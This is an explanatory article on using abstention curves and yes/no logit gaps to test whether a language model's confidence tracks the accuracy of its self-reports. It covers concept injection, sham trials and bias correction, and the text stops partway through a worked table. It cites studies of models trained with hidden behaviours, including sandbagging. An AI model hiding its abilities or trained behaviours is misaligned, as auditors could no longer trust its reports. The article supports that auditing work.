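# Abstention curves for testing whether a model's confidence tracks the correctness of its self-reports

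## Self-reports with known answers, and what an abstention curve adds

A self-report is a language model's answer to a question about its own state, computation or behaviour, such as whether training left it with a hidden habit or whether someone has just altered the numbers passing through its network. An abstention curve is a way to test whether the model's confidence in its self-reports tracks their correctness. An experimenter asks a yes-or-no question in many trials where she already knows the true answer. She then sorts the answers by confidence, drops the least confident a few at a time, and checks how well the remaining answers separate true cases from false ones.

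The method borrows from machine learning and psychology. Classifiers that answer only when confident are an old idea in machine learning. In psychology, *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviewed ways to measure how closely a person's confidence follows their accuracy from trial to trial.

### Knowing the truth from somewhere else

A model's fluent self-report is weak evidence about the model, because its training data contain many people's descriptions of their inner lives and it can produce similar ones whether or not they fit. Even an accurate report may not come from introspection. A model that describes itself as a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey (2026) therefore argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot separate introspection from confabulation. Ordinary benchmarks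 don't help either, because they grade a model's answer without any record of the computation behind it. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a true account of that computation therefore gets the same score as a merely plausible one.

The experimenter needs to know a fact about the model without asking it, and the surest way is to make a fact true of the model herself.

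One way to get self-reports with known answers is to alter the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads and writes. Lindsey did this with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a word, he asked the model to talk about that word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that "thoughts" might be injected, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the activations at a chosen layer while it answered. Trials with the injection are present cases, because the state the model is asked about is there, and trials without it are absent cases.

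An absent case is most useful when it is also a sham trial, run exactly like a present case but with nothing altered. If the prompts differed, the model could answer from the prompt. Ferrara pairs each intervention with a sham on the same item, a practice he traces to the catch trials of psychophysics. His interventions go beyond concepts and include zeroing activations, rescaling them, adding noise, and swapping in values from another run. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject a concept only while the model processes an earlier turn of the conversation, and remove it before they ask. The model can then rely only on what its stored record of the earlier turn retains.

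Sham trials can't rule out the possibility that an injection might push a model towards "yes" on any question, which would look like detection. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran similar checks, with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

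The other usual way is to train a behaviour into a model and then ask about it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, use the term behavioural self-awareness for the ability to describe such learned behaviours accurately. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built several hundred models for this purpose. In one example, they instructed the base model to play down car safety problems, then trained a new model on its outputs to do the same without the instruction. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used seven models with a hidden behaviour and one control without. On some of the seven, an existing method for eliciting self-reports produced almost no true reports. More than 95% of responses confidently described the wrong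 behaviour, and only someone who knew which behaviour had been trained in could have seen the error.

The truth is less certain for trained behaviours than for injections, because the experimenter knows what the training data contained but not exactly what the model learned. Shenoy and colleagues examined one model that reported a behaviour it had picked up by generalisation, without direct training. A grader working only from the training data would have marked that report false. A careful design therefore measures the behaviour as well as the report. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the experimenters trained models to weigh the features of, say, two flats by randomly chosen amounts. They used separate decision trials to measure the weights the models had acquired, then compared these with the weights the models reported.

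### Hits, false alarms and selectivity

For yes-or-no reports, two shares summarise the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of present cases in which the model reports "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of absent cases in which it does. Their difference is the selectivity:

S = H − F

It is 0 for a model whose reports don't depend on the truth and 1 for a model that is always right. The table gives its value for some simple ways of answering. The last column gives the balanced accuracy, A, which many papers report instead.

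| How the model reports | H | F | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" in one present case out of five, never in an absent case | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A model that always says "yes" catches every alteration and has a selectivity of zero. Real models can come close to zero selectivity too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It claimed to detect an injection in roughly 40% of the trials that had one, which would look like real detection if it had not also claimed to detect one in 42.3% of the trials that had none.

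Plain accuracy, the share of all reports that are correct, is a poor substitute for S because it depends on the mix of cases. If nine trials in ten are present cases, always saying "yes" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving the two kinds of case equal weight:

A = ½[P(yes | present) + P(no | absent)] = ½[H + (1 − F)]

Rearranging gives S = 2A − 1, so selectivity and balanced accuracy carry the same information on different scales. With one of their prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an average probability of "yes" of 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one, and they report a balanced accuracy of 69.6%. Subtracting the two probabilities gives S of about 0.39, as does converting the balanced accuracy. The choice of scale affects how good a result sounds, since a balanced accuracy of 60% can sound respectable but is equivalent to a selectivity of 0.2.

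Some published differences of this kind are not exactly H minus F. Lindsey reports a "net performance" that counts a detection only when the model also names the injected concept, so it is lower than a selectivity based on detection alone. Shenoy and colleagues tested their method on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag (to hide abilities by underperforming). These models claimed something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. This gives a selectivity of about 0.17, but the absent cases come from different models, so they are a looser comparison than shams.

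The word "selectivity" has another meaning in the neighbouring field of probing, where researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read some property from a model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels, which the probe can solve only by memorising. One of their probes scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Recent work such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses this definition, which does not involve hits or false alarms.

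### Ten cases sorted by confidence

Selectivity does not distinguish a hesitant "yes" from an emphatic one. Suppose each report also has a confidence measure, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". Here are ten invented cases, half present and half absent, ordered from most to least confident.

| Rank by confidence | Truth | Report | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | yes | yes |
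| 2 | absent | no | yes |
| 3 | present | yes | yes |
| 4 | absent | no | yes |
| 5 | absent | yes | no |
| 6 | present | yes | yes |
| 7 | present | no | no |
| 8 | absent | no | yes |
| 9 | absent | yes | no |
| 10 | present | no | no |

Across all ten cases, the model says "yes" in three of the five present cases (H = 0.6) and two of the five absent ones (F = 0.4), so S = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If we drop the two least confident reports, ranks 9 and 10, H becomes 3/4, F becomes 1/4, and S rises to 0.5. The coverage, c, is the share of cases kept, here 0.8. The abstention curve plots S against c as more cases are dropped. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation for the same reports with the confidence order reversed.

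| Coverage | H | F | S | S with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

At full coverage the two orderings are indistinguishable, because the reports are the same. Lower down they could hardly differ more. In the original order the confident reports are the good ones, and in the reversed order they are worse than useless. (With four cases left, one changed report moves S by a half, so nobody should conclude anything from a real curve this short.)

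The reversed pattern also occurs outside contrived examples. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. In the group of photographs where it was least accurate, its accuracy fell further as they discarded more of its least confident predictions.

Jones and colleagues plot selective accuracy, the share of kept predictions that are correct, which is different from selectivity. If a model always says "yes" and the kept cases are nine present and one absent, its selective accuracy is 0.9, but its selectivity is 0. Its selectivity stays 0 whichever cases the experimenter drops, as long as some of each kind remain.

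### Being right, ranking and calibration

People use "the model's confidence is good" to mean several things, and an abstention curve bears on only some of them.

The height of the curve at full coverage shows how often the reports are right. Its slope depends on whether confidence ranks right reports above wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity and forecasters call resolution or discrimination. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a direct measure of this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The ten cases above contain six correct reports and four wrong ones, so there are 24 ways to pair a correct report with a wrong one. The correct report has the higher confidence in 21 of these pairs, which gives 0.875.

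A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to keep. Confidence can also rank right answers above wrong ones perfectly even when it is badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) has a milder case, a model with 80% accuracy that states 95% when right and 60% when wrong. Its confidence averages 88%, eight points too high, but a user can still tell which answers to trust.

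An abstention curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged. The curve therefore cannot reveal a calibration problem, and such a problem does not affect it. Prioritizing ranking over calibration seems right for self-reports. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that rescaling can often fix poor calibration afterwards, while a poor ranking typically requires changes to the model or its training.

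Comparisons between two models need more care because, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* warns, a difference in ranking may only reflect a difference in how well the models do the task. A model with a stronger internal signal of the injection will tend to give better reports and rank them better, even if it has no special ability to judge its own answers. Psychologists try to correct for this with ratios such as meta-d′/d′, which express metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

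### Who does the abstaining

In most writing on language models, including the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), abstention means that the model itself declines to answer. For an abstention curve, the model answers "yes" or "no" on every trial, and the experimenter discards the least confident answers afterwards. The experimenter therefore sets the coverage exactly, and every point on the curve is computed from the same set of answers.

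A model's refusals are hard to interpret, though letting it say "I don't know" would be simpler. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told twelve versions of small open models to answer trivia questions only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding far more to the wording than to the threshold.

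Questions about inner states probably make this worse, since a refusal may reflect trained reluctance instead of doubt. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained not to refuse did better. Testing whether a model's own abstentions follow its confidence requires a separate experiment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes one, in which the experimenters measured confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain.

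### What a user could do with the curve

Several ways of supervising AI systems already rely on self-reports. Ferrara lists monitoring a model's written reasoning, self-critique, and asking a model how sure it is. These methods all assume that a model's account of itself contains information about its internal processes. An auditor who wants to know what a model learned in training may rely on its answers in the same way.

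Suppose the auditor's model has a selectivity of 0.2, with H = 0.6 and F = 0.4, on test cases split evenly between present and absent. Six in ten of its reports are correct, which is too few to act on. If the abstention curve climbs to 0.8 as coverage drops to 0.3, then nine in ten of the most confident 30% of reports are correct. She can use those and check the rest by other means, such as a probe on the activations. If the curve is flat, a confident report deserves no more weight than a hesitant one. If it falls, the confident reports she would be most inclined to believe are the most likely to be wrong.

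Even in the good case, how often a "yes" is right depends on how common the state is outside the laboratory. With H = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a "yes" is right nine times in ten if the state is present in half the cases, but only about one time in twelve if it is present in one case in a hundred.

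## The logit gap as a measure of confidence

To sort self-reports by confidence, an experimenter needs a number for each report, which they can calculate from the model's logits. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before writing anything. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it, so the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" shows which answer the model favours and by how much.

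### From the prompt to a number

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used the method in a plain form on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They injected a concept at one sentence of the prompt, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there and told it to respond with YES or NO. At the position where the reply would begin, they read off two logits and took the difference:

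s = logit(yes) − logit(no)

The sign of s gives the report, and |s| gives the confidence. A gap of 0.3 is a low-confidence "yes", and a gap of −4 is a high-confidence "no". As long as "yes" or "no" has the highest logit of any token, the sign matches what the model would write under greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.

The prompt has to make the answer the first thing the model writes. If it invites an explanation, the reply will start with something like "I" or "Let", and the logits of "yes" and "no" at that position mean little. Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem, because once the reasoning states the answer, the gap is extreme on every trial. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) avoided this with Google's Gemini Flash 3 by cutting each reasoning trace at 90% of its length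 and asking for the answer there. The model's accuracy at that point did not differ significantly from its accuracy after the full trace, but its gaps still varied in size.

Most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", each with and without a leading space. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, pools the variants of "True" and "False", and the same formula works for "yes" and "no":

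logit(yes) = ln Σ exp(ℓ), summed over the logits ℓ of every token that counts as "yes"

Pooling the probabilities of different spellings of an answer can change the report. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "YES" 0.05, and gives "No" 0.25 and "NO" 0.20. The gap between "Yes" and "No" alone is 0.18, a weak "yes". The gap between the totals, 0.35 and 0.45, is −0.25, a weak "no". The experimenter should therefore fix the list of tokens before looking at any results.

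### The gap as log-odds

A model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. If we call that sum Z, then P(yes) = exp(logit(yes)) / Z and P(no) = exp(logit(no)) / Z. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

P(yes) / P(no) = exp(s), so s = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

The gap s is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". If we consider only these two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). For s = 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the probability of "yes" is about 0.88. With some commercial models, an experimenter can see only probabilities, but can still compute the gap by subtracting the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes".

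Because Z cancels, the gap is also a safer measure than a single raw logit. Adding 5 to every logit raises the top logit by 5 but leaves the gap and the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) compared the top probability with the top raw logit as measures of confidence, using AUROC, the pairwise ranking measure from the ten-case example (0.5 is guessing). The probability scored higher in ten of the twelve models for which they had both.

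Because of this cancelling, s does not show how much probability the two answers have in total. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give a gap of about 2, and so do 0.0088 and 0.0012. In the second case the model will almost certainly write something else, perhaps a sentence beginning "I don't notice", and a report of "yes" would misrepresent it. P(yes) + P(no) is worth recording on every trial, to check whether the results hold without the trials where it is low. Plaut and colleagues had a similar problem with replies that contained no recognisable answer, and counted them as wrong with zero confidence. That is reasonable for a quiz but would be odd for a self-report, because an unparseable reply is neither a correct report nor an incorrect one.

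Some questions have more than two possible answers, as when Hahami and colleagues asked, in another experiment, which of ten sentences had received the injection. The natural counterpart of |s| is then the gap between the highest and second-highest logit among the options, which reduces to |s| when there are two. The top probability, the difference between the top two probabilities and the logit gap all rank trials identically when there are two options, but can rank them differently when there are more. For example, a model that spreads its probability over four options as 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02 has a higher top probability than one with 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, but a much smaller logit gap (0.11 against 0.69).

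### Temperature keeps the order and bias changes it

Temperature scaling, the usual way to improve the calibration of a model's confidence, divides all logits by one positive number T. The gap s becomes s / T, so every report keeps its sign and the ranking by |s| stays the same. The abstention curve therefore doesn't change.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* makes the same claim for the top probability among four options, where it is only approximately true. Take the two distributions above. At T = 1 the first has the higher top probability, 0.50 against 0.40. At T = 0.5 the figures become 0.55 and 0.57, and the order has reversed. The gap between the top two logits has no such problem, because T divides it like any other difference between logits. (It does matter that all trials share one temperature. Scaling two groups of trials differently and then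 pooling them can reorder them.)

Answer bias is more troublesome than a change of scale because it changes the order of the gaps by size. A model may lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the truth, which adds a constant b to every gap. Here are four invented trials, first without a bias and then with a bias of −2, which favours "no".

| Trial | Gap without bias | Confidence rank | Gap with b = −2 | Confidence rank |
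|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 (yes) | 1 | +1.0 (yes) | 3 |
| B | −2.4 (no) | 2 | −4.4 (no) | 1 |
| C | +1.2 (yes) | 3 | −0.8 (no) | 4 |
| D | −0.8 (no) | 4 | −2.8 (no) | 2 |

Trial A had the strongest evidence but now ranks third in confidence. Trial D, which had the weakest evidence, has moved up to second because the bias favors the answer it already gave. Trial C has changed its report. The signed gaps still run A, C, D, B from highest to lowest, so an AUROC that compares the signed gaps of present and absent cases would be the same. But the changes in the reports and their confidence can flatten an abstention curve or even make it fall.

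Models have shown biases this large. Hahami and colleagues measured an average gap of −3.96 when they injected nothing, or odds of about 52 to 1 in favour of "no". If an injection moved such a gap three logits towards "yes", the model would still answer "no". In one task, Kumaran and colleagues showed the vision-language model Qwen 2.5 7B two circles, one above the other, and asked which was larger, ABOVE or BELOW. A curve fitted to its choices implies that it would answer "BELOW" only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equal. The lower circle had to be nearly 6% wider for the two answers to be equally likely.

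### Three ways to set a baseline

The remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it:

corrected gap = s − b̂

where b̂ is the estimate. The report and the confidence then come from the sign and size of the corrected gap. The difficulty is in finding b̂, and each way of doing so rests on an assumption.

The experimenter can estimate the bias by averaging the gap over trials with no injection, as Hahami and colleagues did to get their −3.96. This assumes the bias is the same with and without an injection, so it fails if the injection itself pushes the gap towards "yes".

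It also puts zero at the centre of the absent cases, so about half of them come out as "yes" and selectivity can hardly exceed 0.5, however well the gap separates present from absent cases. Suppose the gaps of present and absent cases follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. With zero at the centre of the absent cases, H is 0.98 and F is 0.50, so S is 0.48. With zero halfway between the centres, H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, so S is 0.68. Finding the halfway point requires some present cases with known truth as well as absent ones.

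An unaltered model produces the same logits every time it runs on the same prompt. If the experimenter subtracts each item's own no-injection gap, every no-injection case becomes exactly zero and she can't measure a false-alarm rate. The baseline therefore has to come from other items.

**Swapped answer labels.** A model that answers with letters may be biased towards one of them. To correct for this, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked each question twice, first with M for "yes" and V for "no", then with the letters swapped. If e is the evidence for "yes" and k is the bias towards M, the first version gives a logit gap of e + k and the second gives e − k, so their average is e. The method assumes that the bias is equally strong in both versions.

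The swap doesn't remove a preference for the meaning "yes", because that preference enters both versions with the same sign. Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen still strongly favoured affirmative answers after the swap, so they analysed only the questions whose true answer was "yes". That suited their purpose, but in a study of self-reports it would remove all the absent cases.

Asking the question both ways would cancel such a preference. The experimenter asks once whether someone altered the activations, and once whether the activations are unaltered. If the first gap is e + b and the second is −e + b, half their difference is e. The subtraction also cancels any push towards "yes" from the injection. However, this method assumes that the model understands both questions equally well, but small models often handle negation badly.

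**Unrelated control questions.** Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, put a number on the kind of check that Lindsey made with unrelated questions. They ask, for example, whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and measure how far the injection moves the gap on that question. The part of the movement that belongs to detection is then

net change = (s with injection − s without) for the detection question − (s with injection − s without) for the control question

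Each question needs its own no-injection value, because the model's knowledge about the Moon is part of its gap on that question. The method can detect a bias that exists only during the injection, which the average over no-injection trials can't. It assumes that the injection pushes both questions equally, and controls that all have the answer "no" can't fully test this. An injection that scrambles the model might shrink every gap towards zero. A control gap that shrinks from −8 to −5 looks like a push of +3 towards "yes", but the gap on a question with the answer "yes" would have shrunk from +8 to +5. Including controls with both answers would distinguish a push from shrinkage.

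Whichever method she uses, the experimenter should not choose b̂ by picking the value that works best on the trials she will score. If the gaps for 20 present and 20 absent cases contain no information, the true selectivity is zero, but the best cutoff for those 40 cases gives a selectivity of about 0.17 on average. That is nearly as large as some of the published effects in the previous section. Calibration studies avoid this problem by fitting on separate data. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* set its temperature on 1,000 questions that it did not use in the main experiment, and Phalod held out a fifth of each dataset.

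### Stated confidence and repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to reading logits is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model that can reply, including commercial ones that don't reveal probabilities. But the numbers are often coarse. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for its confidence from 0 to 100 on a hard set of exam questions. More than 98% of the replies were 100, which is too little variation to sort the trials by confidence.

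Kumaran mainly asked what stated confidence measures. In the first phase, four models that don't reason before answering completed two sets of multiple-choice questions. Kumaran recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, then asked for its confidence in a separate step. In the second phase, each model saw its own answer again and decided whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The models did not know during the first phase that they would face this choice.

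The option probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.53 to 0.65 when the models picked from ten verbal grades, and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. With the verbal grades, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for that decision than for correctness. For option probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of eight combinations of model and question set.

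Such a difference could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some level. Stated confidence would then predict abstention well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shares with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness only at near chance. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. An abstention curve built on stated confidence could therefore be flat even for a model whose logit gap ranks its answers by correctness quite well.

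*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for the option probabilities. A decoder trained on the activations just before the answer recovered more information about the model's confidence than either measure contained. The experimenters then averaged the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the activations while the model answered made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. So the model appears to use an internal confidence signal that the logit gap measures imperfectly.

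The other common alternative is repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness and the experimenter counts how often it says "yes". For a one-word answer, this slowly estimates a probability that the logit gap gives exactly. It also distinguishes poorly between the most confident answers. A gap of 4 corresponds to a 98% probability of "yes" and a gap of 6 to 99.8%. Ten samples will be unanimous about 83% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so most such trials tie. These are the trials that remain when coverage is low. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons before answering, because different samples may follow different lines of reasoning.

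*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling can fail badly. The paper tested open models on factual questions before and after the post-training that turns them into assistants. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, had an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the assistants. Of the wrong answers the assistants gave with at least 95% probability, 68.4% stayed the same under repeated sampling. The loss of resolution just described may explain part of this, since post-training made the probabilities more extreme. These results don't show that the logits themselves had stopped ranking the answers.

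### What the gap tells about ordinary questions

Most of the evidence that logits track correctness comes from quizzes, because their answer keys are easy to obtain. In 2024, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh gave fourteen chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions in two phrasings, nearly 600,000 prompts in all, and used the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence. Most models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). But the more accurate models were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, which AUROC measures (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83). Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly.

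These models are old now, but the pattern fits the earlier warning that a good ranking tends to come with good performance on the task. If a model can barely tell an injection from a sham, its confidence may be of little use, whatever its general ability. Plaut and colleagues also found that 20 labelled questions were enough to choose an abstention threshold that improved the models' scores when wrong answers carried a penalty.

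Phalod's study comes closer in form to a self-report, because the model answers a True-or-False question about something it has just done. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question, then was shown its answer and judged whether that answer was correct. The gap between the logits for "True" and "False" was the measure of confidence. The table compares this gap with the probability the model originally gave its answer, based on the average log-likelihood per token of each option. ARC-Challenge contains hard science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

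| Model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: AUROC, first answer | ARC: AUROC, True/False gap | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: AUROC, first answer | TruthfulQA: AUROC, True/False gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
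| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Phalod's best result came from Qwen 7B on science questions. The half of its answers with the highest True/False gap had an error rate of 12%, compared with 36% for the half with the highest first-answer probability. But TinyLlama's gap on TruthfulQA tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Asking Qwen 1.5B to audit its answer, instead of simply asking whether it was correct, raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62. The weakest results mostly come from models that were close to guessing on the questions themselves, so they are weak evidence about whether a competent model can check its own work.

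A measure that needs no second question often did nearly as well or better. Scoring each option by its total log-likelihood, without dividing by its length, gave Qwen 7B an AUROC of 0.74 on TruthfulQA. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the two ways of scoring sometimes choose different answers and Phalod graded each on its own choices. It still shows that how well the gap predicts correctness depends a good deal on which logits are used to compute it.

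The gap might reflect only how easy the question is. Easy questions produce both large gaps and correct answers, which could explain all these correlations. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this with images whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one task, the model saw two patches of visual noise and chose the one with higher contrast. The experimenters varied the difference in contrast and generated many different patches at each level of difficulty. A model gives identical logits for identical images, so the different patches provided the trial-to-trial variation that sensory noise causes in people.

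Among images of equal difficulty, Qwen was still more often right when its gap was larger. The contrast difference alone predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the size of the gap alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. As the contrast difference grew, gaps became larger on correct trials and smaller on errors. This is expected if the gap reflects a noisy internal quantity with a boundary at zero. When the evidence is strong, noise rarely pushes that quantity to the wrong side of the boundary, and when it does, the quantity usually ends up close to zero.

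The pattern also held when the model compared the populations of two cities from memory, though it was right only 61.8% of the time. With blurred pictures of more complicated scenes, the gap still helped predict correctness even after accounting for the amount of blur, but gaps on errors no longer shrank as the pictures became clearer. Detecting an injected concept may resemble either case. Experimenters can set the strength of an injection, as they can set contrast, but they don't know how much evidence a given strength produces inside the model.

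Kumaran and colleagues also let Qwen withdraw its contrast judgements, telling it to abstain if it thought its answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It abstained on 87.7% of trials, although 91.2% of the answers it withdrew were right. Qwen therefore applied the threshold very poorly, but it ranked its answers very well, since those it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all answers. Its choices agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that dropped the answers with the smallest logit gaps.

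The evidence is least encouraging for the most confident answers. Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of 95% or more as the base models did. In Mistral 7B, the logit gap between the top two tokens stayed near zero for most of the network and then rose past 4 in the last few layers, following the same pattern whether the confident answer was right or wrong. Other methods of catching the confident errors fared little better. A threshold on the spread of the output probabilities removed only 4.8% of them when it had to keep 97% of the correct answers.

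The right and wrong answers were alike partly because they were all selected for a probability above 95%, which requires a large final gap, so their gaps could differ little. Part of the tenfold increase arose because the post-trained models gave far more answers of any kind with such high probability. Llama 3.1 8B passed the 95% mark on 6.5% of questions before post-training and on 25% afterwards. The share of wrong answers among them rose from 2.6% to 10.7%, which is a serious deterioration but a much smaller one than the raw count suggests. The post-trained model was right on 46% of all questions, and keeping only its most confident quarter raised its accuracy to 89%. The gap was therefore useful for separating the confident answers from the rest, but much less useful for finding the one in nine confident answers that was wrong.

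## Building the curve: what happens when the least confident cases are dropped

With a logit gap and a known truth for every trial, building the curve takes only sorting and counting.

1. Record the gap s for every present and absent case, after subtracting any bias estimate fixed beforehand.
2. Count a report as "yes" if s is positive and "no" if it is negative.
3. Sort all cases by |s|, largest first.
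4. Keep the top fraction c of the list.
5. Compute H, F and S = H − F for the kept cases.
6. Plot S against c, lower c by a step, and return to step 4.

Lowering c has the same effect as raising a cutoff t and keeping only cases with |s| of at least t. (A gap of exactly zero favours neither answer, and the simplest treatment is to count it as half a "yes".)

Machine learning has a close relative called the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate of the kept cases, or selective risk, against coverage. Unlike selectivity, the error rate depends on the mix of cases, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) warns that accuracy alone often fails when one class is much rarer than the other. Since H is the accuracy on kept present cases and 1 − F the accuracy on kept absent cases, selectivity at coverage c is

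S(c) = accuracy on kept present cases + accuracy on kept absent cases − 1

S can therefore rise while one of the two accuracies falls, provided the other rises more. It is worth plotting both next to S.

### Twenty cases by hand

Here are twenty invented cases, ten present and ten absent, already sorted by the size of the gap.

| Rank | Truth | Gap s | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | +3.1 | yes |
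| 2 | present | +2.6 | yes |
| 3 | absent | −2.4 | yes |
| 4 | present | +2.2 | yes |
| 5 | present | +1.9 | yes |
| 6 | present | +1.7 | yes |
| 7 | absent | +1.6 | no |
| 8 | absent | −1.5 | yes |
| 9 | present | −1.4 | no |
| 10 | absent | −1.2 | yes |
| 11 | present | +1.1 | yes |
| 12 | absent | +0.9 | no |
| 13 | present | +0.8 | yes |
| 14 | absent | −0.7 | yes |
| 15 | present | −0.6 | no |
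| 16 | absent | −0.5 | yes |
| 17 | absent | +0.4 | no |
| 18 | present | −0.3 | no |
| 19 | absent | +0.2 | no |
| 20 | absent | −0.1 | yes |

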